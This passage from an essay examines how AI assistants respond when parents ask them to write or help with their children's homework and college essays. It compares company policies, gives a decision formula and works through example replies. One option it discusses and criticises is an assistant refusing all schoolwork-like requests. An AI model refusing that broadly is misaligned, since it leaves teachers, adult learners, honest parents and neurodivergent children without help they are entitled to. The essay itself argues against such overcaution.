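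Under Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), users could not "plagiarize or engage in other forms of academic dishonesty". The current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, omits the phrase "academic dishonesty" and lists plagiarism and submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution" among prohibited fraudulent and abusive practices.

The new rule is broader in that it also covers an employee who submits a report. It also leaves room for teachers who allow AI. But it fits a parent awkwardly, since the parent asks for the essay and the child submits it. Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who enters a request, and the sensible reading is that a parent can't avoid the rule by having someone else submit the essay. The word "or" is less clear. At a school that bans AI, a pupil who wrote "by Claude" at the top of an essay would have given attribution without permission,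 which would be honest but still break the school's rules.

Anthropic's rules also cover colleges. If a college uses Claude to help rank or reject applicants, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the college must tell applicants that it used AI. Applicants who suspect that software is scoring their essays can therefore point out that colleges must disclose AI use too, at least when the software is Claude.

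Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI, dated December 2024, forbids users to pass off AI-generated content as solely human work in order to deceive. Of the three companies' rules, this one most directly describes what is wrong with submitting a chatbot's essay as the child's own. It applies whether or not the task counts as academic work.

Companies can enforce these terms against users. OpenAI warns that people who break its rules may lose access, and Anthropic may warn, limit or ban users who break its own. But banning a use in the terms doesn't settle what the model should do when someone asks for it. A pub that serves an obviously drunk customer can't excuse itself by pointing to a sign that forbids drunkenness. Similarly, if a parent tells an assistant that the essay will break the college's rules, the company can't rely entirely on the parent's agreement to terms that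 forbid it.

### What companies tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority among instructions fundamentally unchanged.

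OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then the user's. The model should do what the user asks unless a higher-ranking rule or instruction conflicts with it. OpenAI reserves its unbreakable rules mainly for dangers such as catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking, and a parent who has AI write a child's essay usually breaks no law. Taken alone, these provisions give the model little reason to refuse. OpenAI defends this approach in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a way to protect human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and accepts that some people will dislike the result in particular cases.

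Other parts of the guidance call for more caution. The model should consider what third parties would probably want when it interprets a request, and a teacher would plainly want the pupil to do the work. OpenAI also discusses a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline, but offer to help with an appeal or with finding someone who can deal with the delay. Similarly, a parent who wants a strong college application has a legitimate aim but can pursue it dishonestly. The comparison isn't exact, because forging a signature is typically a crime and writing someone else's application essay typically isn't.

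When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions. The model should refuse to help someone get away with shoplifting, but it can tell a shop owner which methods thieves commonly use, even though the person asking might be a thief lying about who they are. OpenAI treats that kind of lie as misuse by a person rather than bad behaviour by the model. By the same reasoning, a model that wrote a sample history essay for a parent would have done nothing wrong if the parent secretly planned to submit it. This reasoning no longer applies once the parent has explained the plan.

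OpenAI also discourages moralising. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. The model also shouldn't make it its own goal to be "an enforcer of laws or morality". A model that followed this guidance wouldn't report a parent to the school, but it could still decline to write the essay, because refusing to take part in a deception is different from policing it.

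OpenAI's October 2026 revision gives more guidance on users who may later regret a request. A passage that thezvi quotes uses the example of someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. This would suit a parent who wants a worksheet finished late at night and might feel differently in the morning, but it is less helpful with a parent who has thought about it all weekend and still wants the essay.

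Respecting the user's choices also leaves open whose choices count. When a mother orders an essay that her daughter wanted to write herself, she exercises her own agency but reduces her daughter's. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI added principles on strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act, and on following relevant social norms. Authorship rules are arguably such norms, so the model would have reason to consider the teacher even when the parent has no doubts.

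OpenAI discusses parents in some places, but not as people who might ask for dishonest schoolwork. In one example in the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and the model should avoid spoiling the story in case a parent is listening with a child. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles under which the model encourages teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when serious risks arise. Both instructions are sensible, but they assume the parent is protecting the child. The notes also describe a section meant to discourage emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a different problem from relying on it for homework.

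Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude applies more directly to the parent's request. In it, Anthropic asks the model to act as a highly ethical professional would, which includes not deceiving third parties on a user's behalf. Writing an application essay that a parent openly plans to pass off as their daughter's seems to break that standard. Anthropic also warns against lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical advice, and accepts people relying on the model in ways they would endorse on reflection. The parent may well endorse relying on it here, but the daughter, who isn't the user, loses the writing practice.

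thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. For a parent's request, rules should make the model's response easier to predict, while a more general standard of good conduct may work better in cases the rules don't mention. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A loving parent who wants help with a small deception would make a useful addition.

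### How models respond in practice

A company's written rules imperfectly predict how its assistant will respond to a parent. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the revised Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's tests for measuring how closely its models follow the document.

Two studies described earlier offer indirect evidence on whether AI models refuse to do students' work for them. GPT-4o wrote application essays in a student's voice when Lee and colleagues asked it to, and the plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment gave students answers on request. Both studies used older models, and neither was designed to test refusals. Lee and colleagues also didn't plan to send the essays to a college, so the model did no harm by writing them.

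Testing the complicity argument would require sending models several versions of the same essay request. Some would include the college's rule or a plan to hide the AI's part, and others would leave the purpose unstated. Half would come from a student and half from a parent, to show whether a model is more lenient with a parent who says the essay is for their child than with a teenager making the same request.

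## Which response fits which request

An assistant can write the text a parent asks for, write it and add a short warning, refuse, or help without doing the child's part. A company could train its models to favour any of these, and there is a decent argument for each.

### Four policies

The best reason to write whatever a parent asks for is that she usually knows much more than the assistant, including what the teacher allows, whether her son has a fever and whether anyone will hand the text in. Schools can also enforce their own rules. Google's AI search features come close to this policy. Torney reports in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tried them on 180 homework assignments and they completed every one. The policy fails when the parent has already explained the plan, for instance by typing that the college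 bans AI and that her daughter will sign the declaration anyway.

Refusing anything that looks like schoolwork is hard to talk around. A twelve-year-old who types "I'm his mum, I just want to check his answers" gets the same refusal as one who admits to being twelve. Norway's government is also taking a simple approach with young children by imposing a ban on generative AI in elementary school, according to Mint. But teachers making worksheets, adults on evening courses and parents who have forgotten how to divide fractions all send requests that look like schoolwork. Understood's *How to teach students to use AI responsibly* recommends AI as a support that can make learning more accessible to neurodivergent children, and they would lose that support. Parents would also soon learn to leave out the word "homework", and the assistant would then do the work for everyone except those who were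 open about what it was for.

Writing the text with a brief caution respects the parent's choice and may tell them something they didn't know. A father may not know what his daughter is signing when she applies to college. Talmage (2024), in *Ethical Navigation*, quotes the Common Application's certification, under which a student can lose her place, her course credits and even her degree for a false statement. Reading that might change the father's mind if he didn't yet have an essay, but it is easy to ignore underneath a finished one, and it does nothing about a parent who already knew. Under an answer key, the same caution would just be irritating.

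Many honest parents can get most of what they came for from help that leaves the child's part to the child. In the Turkish maths experiment, the chatbot that gave answers harmed exam scores, while the one that gave hints did no clear damage. But the assistant has to work out which part is the child's, and it can be very tiresome when it gets this wrong. For example, a father checking a finished worksheet at ten at night does not want to be asked what the first step might be. Coaching can also end up replacing the child's work, because enough leading questions will supply the whole argument.

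This is still the best default of the four. An assistant that applied it well would often do what the parent asked, since many requests don't involve the child's part of the work.

### When declining is better than writing

Some simple arithmetic helps with requests whose purpose is unclear. Suppose the assistant can only write the text or decline. Let p be the chance that the family will pass the text off as the child's, H the harm if they do, and C the cost of failing an honest parent. Writing has an expected cost of pH. Declining has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because only honest parents count as failed. Declining is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

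p > C / (C + H)

If C is 1 and H is 3, passing the text off as the child's work does three times as much harm as failing an honest parent, and the threshold is 25%. The table keeps C at 1 and varies H. The values of H are judgements, and other people might choose different ones.

| Task | H | Decline if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ungraded worksheet | 0.25 | 80% |
| Graded history essay | 3 | 25% |
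| College application essay | 19 | 5% |

On these figures, the assistant should give a parent the answers to a worksheet even if it thinks they will probably copy them out. It should decline to write an application essay unless it is at least 95% sure that nobody will submit it. Doubling the estimated harm of a substituted history essay lowers the threshold from 25% to 14%, which changes the decision only when the probability of substitution is between those two figures.

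For the history essay, the assistant has a third option, which is to write a detailed plan and one worked paragraph. Suppose an honest parent loses 0.4 because they wanted to see a whole essay, and the harm is 1 instead of 3 if the child builds the submitted essay on this material. The expected loss is then 0.4(1 − p) + p. The next table compares the three options. The four chances in it are all invented, and the last three come from the imagined groups of 1,000 parents in the discussion of complicity.

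| Request | p | Write it | Plan and one paragraph | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sample essay on the causes of the war | 10% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| An essay on the causes of the war | 30% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| An essay that meets the attached marking criteria | 70% | 2.10 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| An essay in the son's style, with his usual mistakes | 98% | 2.94 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The plan has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 17% and 37.5%, a range that includes the original threshold. In that range the assistant could also ask, "Is this for him to hand in, or for you to see what a good one looks like?" Some parents would lie, but others would say what they wanted.

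The formula assumes that declining prevents the harm. If four in five of the parents who planned to hand in the essay get one elsewhere, declining prevents only a fifth of the harm, and the threshold for the history essay rises from 25% to 62.5%. But honest parents can go elsewhere too, so declining also does them less harm. If both harms shrink in the same proportion, the threshold returns to 25%. Anyone who agrees with Williams that George, a chemist, can refuse a weapons job even if someone keener will take it may not want to discount the harm at all.

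The formula also leaves out the burden that refusal puts on a parent who would hand the work in. That usually seems fair, but it seems less fair to a parent whose school keeps children in at break when they bring an honest note instead of finished homework.

Side constraints don't fit into the formula either. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant may give out worksheet answers even if it believes that seven parents in ten will use them to mislead a teacher. People who think it wrong to help with even a harmless deception would object. But a constraint against any risk of helping to deceive someone would rule out writing almost anything. A constraint that applies only above a certain probability has a different problem, which the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in 2006. Risks that are individually small enough to take can add up to a near certainty. An assistant that grants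 1,000 requests that each carry a 10% risk of deception will almost certainly help with some deceptions, and probably with about 100.

A workable compromise is to apply the constraint to what the parent has disclosed. If a parent says the essay will deceive a college, the assistant should decline without using the formula, which is for cases where it has to guess.

### Requests to grant

**An answer key for checking.** A mother sends a photo of her son's finished subtraction sheet and asks for the answers. The assistant could reply, "Numbers 4 and 9 are wrong because he forgot to borrow. The full key is below." The boy has already done the work, and his mother can now help him with the two he missed. One father whom Wang and colleagues interviewed wanted a tool that would scan the page once and show all the answers.

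People will disagree more about the right response if the sheet in the photo is blank. Baxi suggests in Mint that families could treat AI like a calculator and use it only after the child has tried the problem by hand. That is a good rule for a family, but an assistant that enforced it would annoy many parents and protect very little. If the mother says she plans to copy the answers in pencil, the assistant can offer to write a two-line note to the teacher instead, which would be honest and quicker to copy.

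A father asks how to add a half and a third so that he can teach his daughter. The AI could reply, "You can cut both into sixths. A half is three sixths and a third is two sixths, which makes five sixths. If she gets two fifths, she has added the tops together and the bottoms together." He needs the whole explanation because he will decide how much of it to give her. If the AI refused all schoolwork, he would be unable to help her.

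One mother told Wang and colleagues that generic answers which didn't match the school's requirements made extra work for her. Some people would therefore have the assistant ask which method the class uses before explaining. Others would have it explain first and mention that the school may teach a different method, which seems better when the father is in a hurry.

When a parent asks for comments on a son's draft, the assistant could reply, "His second paragraph blames the alliances but never names one. You could ask him which alliance he means and what it made a country do." The boy still has to find the answer and write the sentence. Listing his spelling mistakes is also safer than returning a corrected copy, which might change his argument.

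Teachers might disagree about how many comments are too many. A boy who follows forty of them may end up with an essay that is more the assistant's than his, and three or four comments on the biggest problems would probably teach him more. Brown would not allow these comments on an application essay.

**When a parent wants help with their own statement for a school**, refusing would be a mistake because the parent is the author. The assistant could say, "What are two or three things you've seen him do that a teacher wouldn't know about? I'll draft the statement from those." But it should not invent a touching story about the boy.

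A school that reads these statements partly to get a sense of the family might object even to an honest draft. But a parent who speaks the school's language badly may have no other way to say what they know about their son. If the school asks for the parent's own words, the parent can write the statement and have the assistant correct it.

### Requests that depend on the details

When a parent asks for a sample essay without saying how it will be used, the assistant could write it, note beside each paragraph what that paragraph does, and add, "If someone has to answer this question themselves, I can help them plan it." Nothing in the request suggests deception. The word "sample" is weak evidence that the parent wants to see how a good essay works, and the notes help show that.

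People who would write whatever a parent asks for and people who worry about cheating disagree most here. Someone who thinks a third of these parents will hand the essay in should prefer the plan and one paragraph. The assistant could also write the sample on a related question, such as the causes of the Second World War, though that would be less helpful to a parent whose child is stuck on the First World War.

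A parent's request for an essay may not show whether the parent is doing the child's work. One mother interviewed by Wang and colleagues, whose child is in the first three years of school, has an app generate an essay when she is busy or too tired to write something herself. She makes a few quick edits and gives it to her child to copy. Whether she has done the child's work depends on whether the teacher wanted a composition or neat handwriting, but her prompt would be much the same in either case.

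A mother pastes in her daughter's 800-word application essay, which has a 650-word limit. The assistant could reply, "Her opening repeats the second paragraph, and cutting it saves about 90 words. I've marked six other sentences, about 120 words, so she can choose what else to cut." This lets the daughter decide what matters most to her and keeps the essay in her own words.

Many sensible people would let the assistant make the cuts, as an English teacher might. The University of California's rules arguably allow this. Even marking sentences to cut would go too far for Brown, and the assistant should say so if it knows the essay is going there. For a class essay that isn't graded on concision, the assistant can cut the text and show what it removed. If the exercise is to summarise a long passage, the child should do the cutting.

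### Requests to decline

If a father asks the assistant to write a graded essay in his daughter's style, it could reply, "I won't write this for her to hand in, but I can help her plan it tonight. If she's ill, I'll draft an email asking her teacher for more time." Two sentences are enough, because the father already knows the essay is supposed to be hers, and a paragraph on academic honesty would only make him feel told off.

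The father might have a better reason for wanting the text in his daughter's style. Rewriting a paragraph in a pupil's own voice is a good way to show her what she could do with it. The assistant can do this with a paragraph from an old essay that the teacher has already marked, and leave the new essay to her. A defender of parental choice would say that the father should decide whether one essay matters this much. He can decide how to spend his own evening, but his choice also affects the teacher and the other pupils, who haven't agreed to it.

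A mother asks for a full application essay based on a list of her daughter's achievements: a debating title, a robotics prize and 200 hours at a food bank. The assistant could reply, "I can't write the essay she'll sign as her own, but I can help her work out what to write about. You could ask her which of these she would have done even if no college ever heard about it, and why." The application has other places for the achievements. The list doesn't include what the girl thinks of them, so the assistant would have to make that up.

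People disagree about how much an AI assistant may help with an essay short of drafting it. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* tells teenagers that AI might organise their ideas or suggest outlines, provided their own thoughts and voice lead. That may be fine for a school essay, but Cornell and Caltech forbid applicants to use AI for outlining, so a family that followed this advice on an application essay could break those colleges' rules. A family that can't afford a coach may reasonably resent the ban. The assistant can still ask the questions a coach would ask, and it should check where the student is applying before it suggests a structure.

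**Requests to make AI text undetectable.** The assistant could reply, "I won't help disguise who wrote this. If your daughter wrote it and you're worried about a false accusation, it's worth saving her notes and earlier drafts, and I'll help her practise explaining how she wrote it." A family that has permission to use AI doesn't need to hide it from the teacher. It would make no sense to write the disguised version and add a brief caution, because the parent is asking for help in not getting caught.

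The fear of a false accusation is reasonable. Talmage, who directs college counselling at a boys' school, imagines a counsellor who suspects that a student used a chatbot. The signs include words such as "delve" and "moreover", fewer spelling mistakes than usual, and exactly 500 words in five paragraphs. A careful student who had just learned to write a five-paragraph essay could show nearly all of them. Some people would therefore help an honest student reword her own essay so that it looks less like AI. This deceives nobody about who wrote it, but it makes her writing worse. Her drafts are better evidence that the work is hers.

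Asking for a less robotic style is different from asking to get past an AI detector. If a parent wants a stiff newsletter to sound friendlier, the AI should make the edit without asking questions.

### Study modes

The companies already offer a version of the fourth policy as a setting for students. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT mode that uses hints, Socratic questions and quizzes instead of giving answers outright. The mode uses the ordinary model with written instructions that OpenAI prepared with teachers and other specialists. Google introduced a similar mode the following month. Heymans's *Guided Learning in Gemini* (2025) says it breaks problems into steps and asks open-ended questions. Its developers told the model to guide students to a homework answer rather than provide it, according to Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more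 effectively*. Anthropic first offered its learning mode to universities and then opened it to all Claude users (Engadget, *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*).

These modes can teach well. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces*, a reviewer deliberately gave the wrong power of ten for 0.000084, and ChatGPT guided the reviewer through the correction step by step.

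Study modes are also easy to avoid. OpenAI lets users switch study mode on and off during a conversation, and its help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer anyway. Torney reports that students using the school version of Gemini can easily leave Guided Learning, and that Guided Learning will also write full essays when asked. Google says in *The world’s information, safely explored* that it believes AI should "guide learning, not give answers", but its search features gave answers for all 180 homework assignments.

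Since August 2026, OpenAI has shown reminders to teenagers who seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, and directed them to study mode. Parents who link their account to their child's can also set "study hours", when new chats start in that mode, but this doesn't apply to chats the teenager has already started. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that parents can't read the chats. This protects the teenager's privacy, but a parent who wants to know how the homework got done has to ask.

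None of this has much effect when a father uses an adult account to request an essay for his son. He could turn on study mode, but a parent who wants a finished essay won't.

It only partly suits honest parents. A mother who wants to relearn algebra can use it as a student would. But OpenAI's example prompts come from people studying for themselves, such as a first-year student revising enzymes. A father checking a finished worksheet needs the answers, and a mother about to explain fractions needs the full method and some idea of where her daughter will go wrong.

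The parents in the study by Wang and colleagues also asked for help planning the evening, including breaks, and for a record of where the child got stuck so that they could adjust the next day. A few wanted a "full handoff", in which AI would take over the tutoring. One father looked forward to going off to do his own thing. The child would still do the schoolwork under a full handoff, as long as the AI took over only the parent's part, which is explaining and being patient.

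### Advice for parents

Most of the advice that schools and charities give parents about AI and homework assumes that the child is the one taking shortcuts. Brookings (2026) suggests that parents try the tools their children use, to see whether these help children think or do the thinking for them. The Family Online Safety Institute's guide to ChatGPT (FOSI, 2025) recommends sitting with a child during early uses and trying study mode together, so that AI becomes "a study aid, not a shortcut". Common Sense Media's *Guide to ChatGPT for Parents and Caregivers* advises asking why a child is turning to AI, since the child may be short of time, under pressure or struggling in a subject. Parents could usefully ask themselves the same question before they open a chatbot.

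The most practical advice gives parents prompts to type. A school district's handout, *AI Parent Night Intro Session*, suggests telling the chatbot that a seventh-grader has to write about a favourite place and having it ask five questions to help the child plan. Another prompt produces practice questions on ancient Egypt, with answers for the parent. Both fit the fourth policy well. A third produces a three-sentence summary of a paragraph from a science textbook. That would help a child who struggles with reading, but if the homework was to summarise the paragraph, the parent would have done it for the child.

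New America's *Experiment No. 38* gives caregivers step-by-step guidance on using a chatbot to help with subjects they have forgotten or never studied. This is partly meant to share the work more fairly, since American women in households with children spend about four times as much time per day on homework help as men do. A father who has always left the maths to his wife because she remembers it could use a chatbot to help with it himself.

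Advice on college applications goes mainly to professionals. NACAC's *Guide to Ethical Practice in College Admission* (2025), from the US association of admissions counsellors, recommends that members teach students and families that submitting false or plagiarised statements is unethical. The association required members to follow its code until 2020 and has only made recommendations since. The guide's new clause on AI calls for transparency, integrity and fairness in counselling and admissions, but doesn't specify what a family may do with an essay. A presentation by PCACAC, the association's regional affiliate for the Potomac and Chesapeake area, notes that the guide is "not directed at students/parents". Families therefore depend on counsellors to pass on this advice, but in 2024 Rubin of foundry10 told Education Week that counsellors had no guidance on AI either. Many colleges now make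 applicants certify that they haven't used AI unethically, according to Gecker.

AI companies also publish guidance for parents. In May 2026, OpenAI added a guide to using ChatGPT at home, according to an update to its *AI literacy resources for teens and parents* (2025). Its earlier family guide recommends asking teenagers to show how they use AI, which is likely to reveal more than asking whether they cheat. The earlier guide could add a short note for parents who are about to ask AI to write the essay, perhaps with the extension email as an example.

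Advice from Stanford (2025) addresses parents' own behaviour more directly. It encourages families to be open about using AI, to avoid using it to bypass assignments, and to model the behaviour they want from their children. A mother could start by telling her son that a chatbot helped her write the school's parent statement and showing him the notes she gave it.
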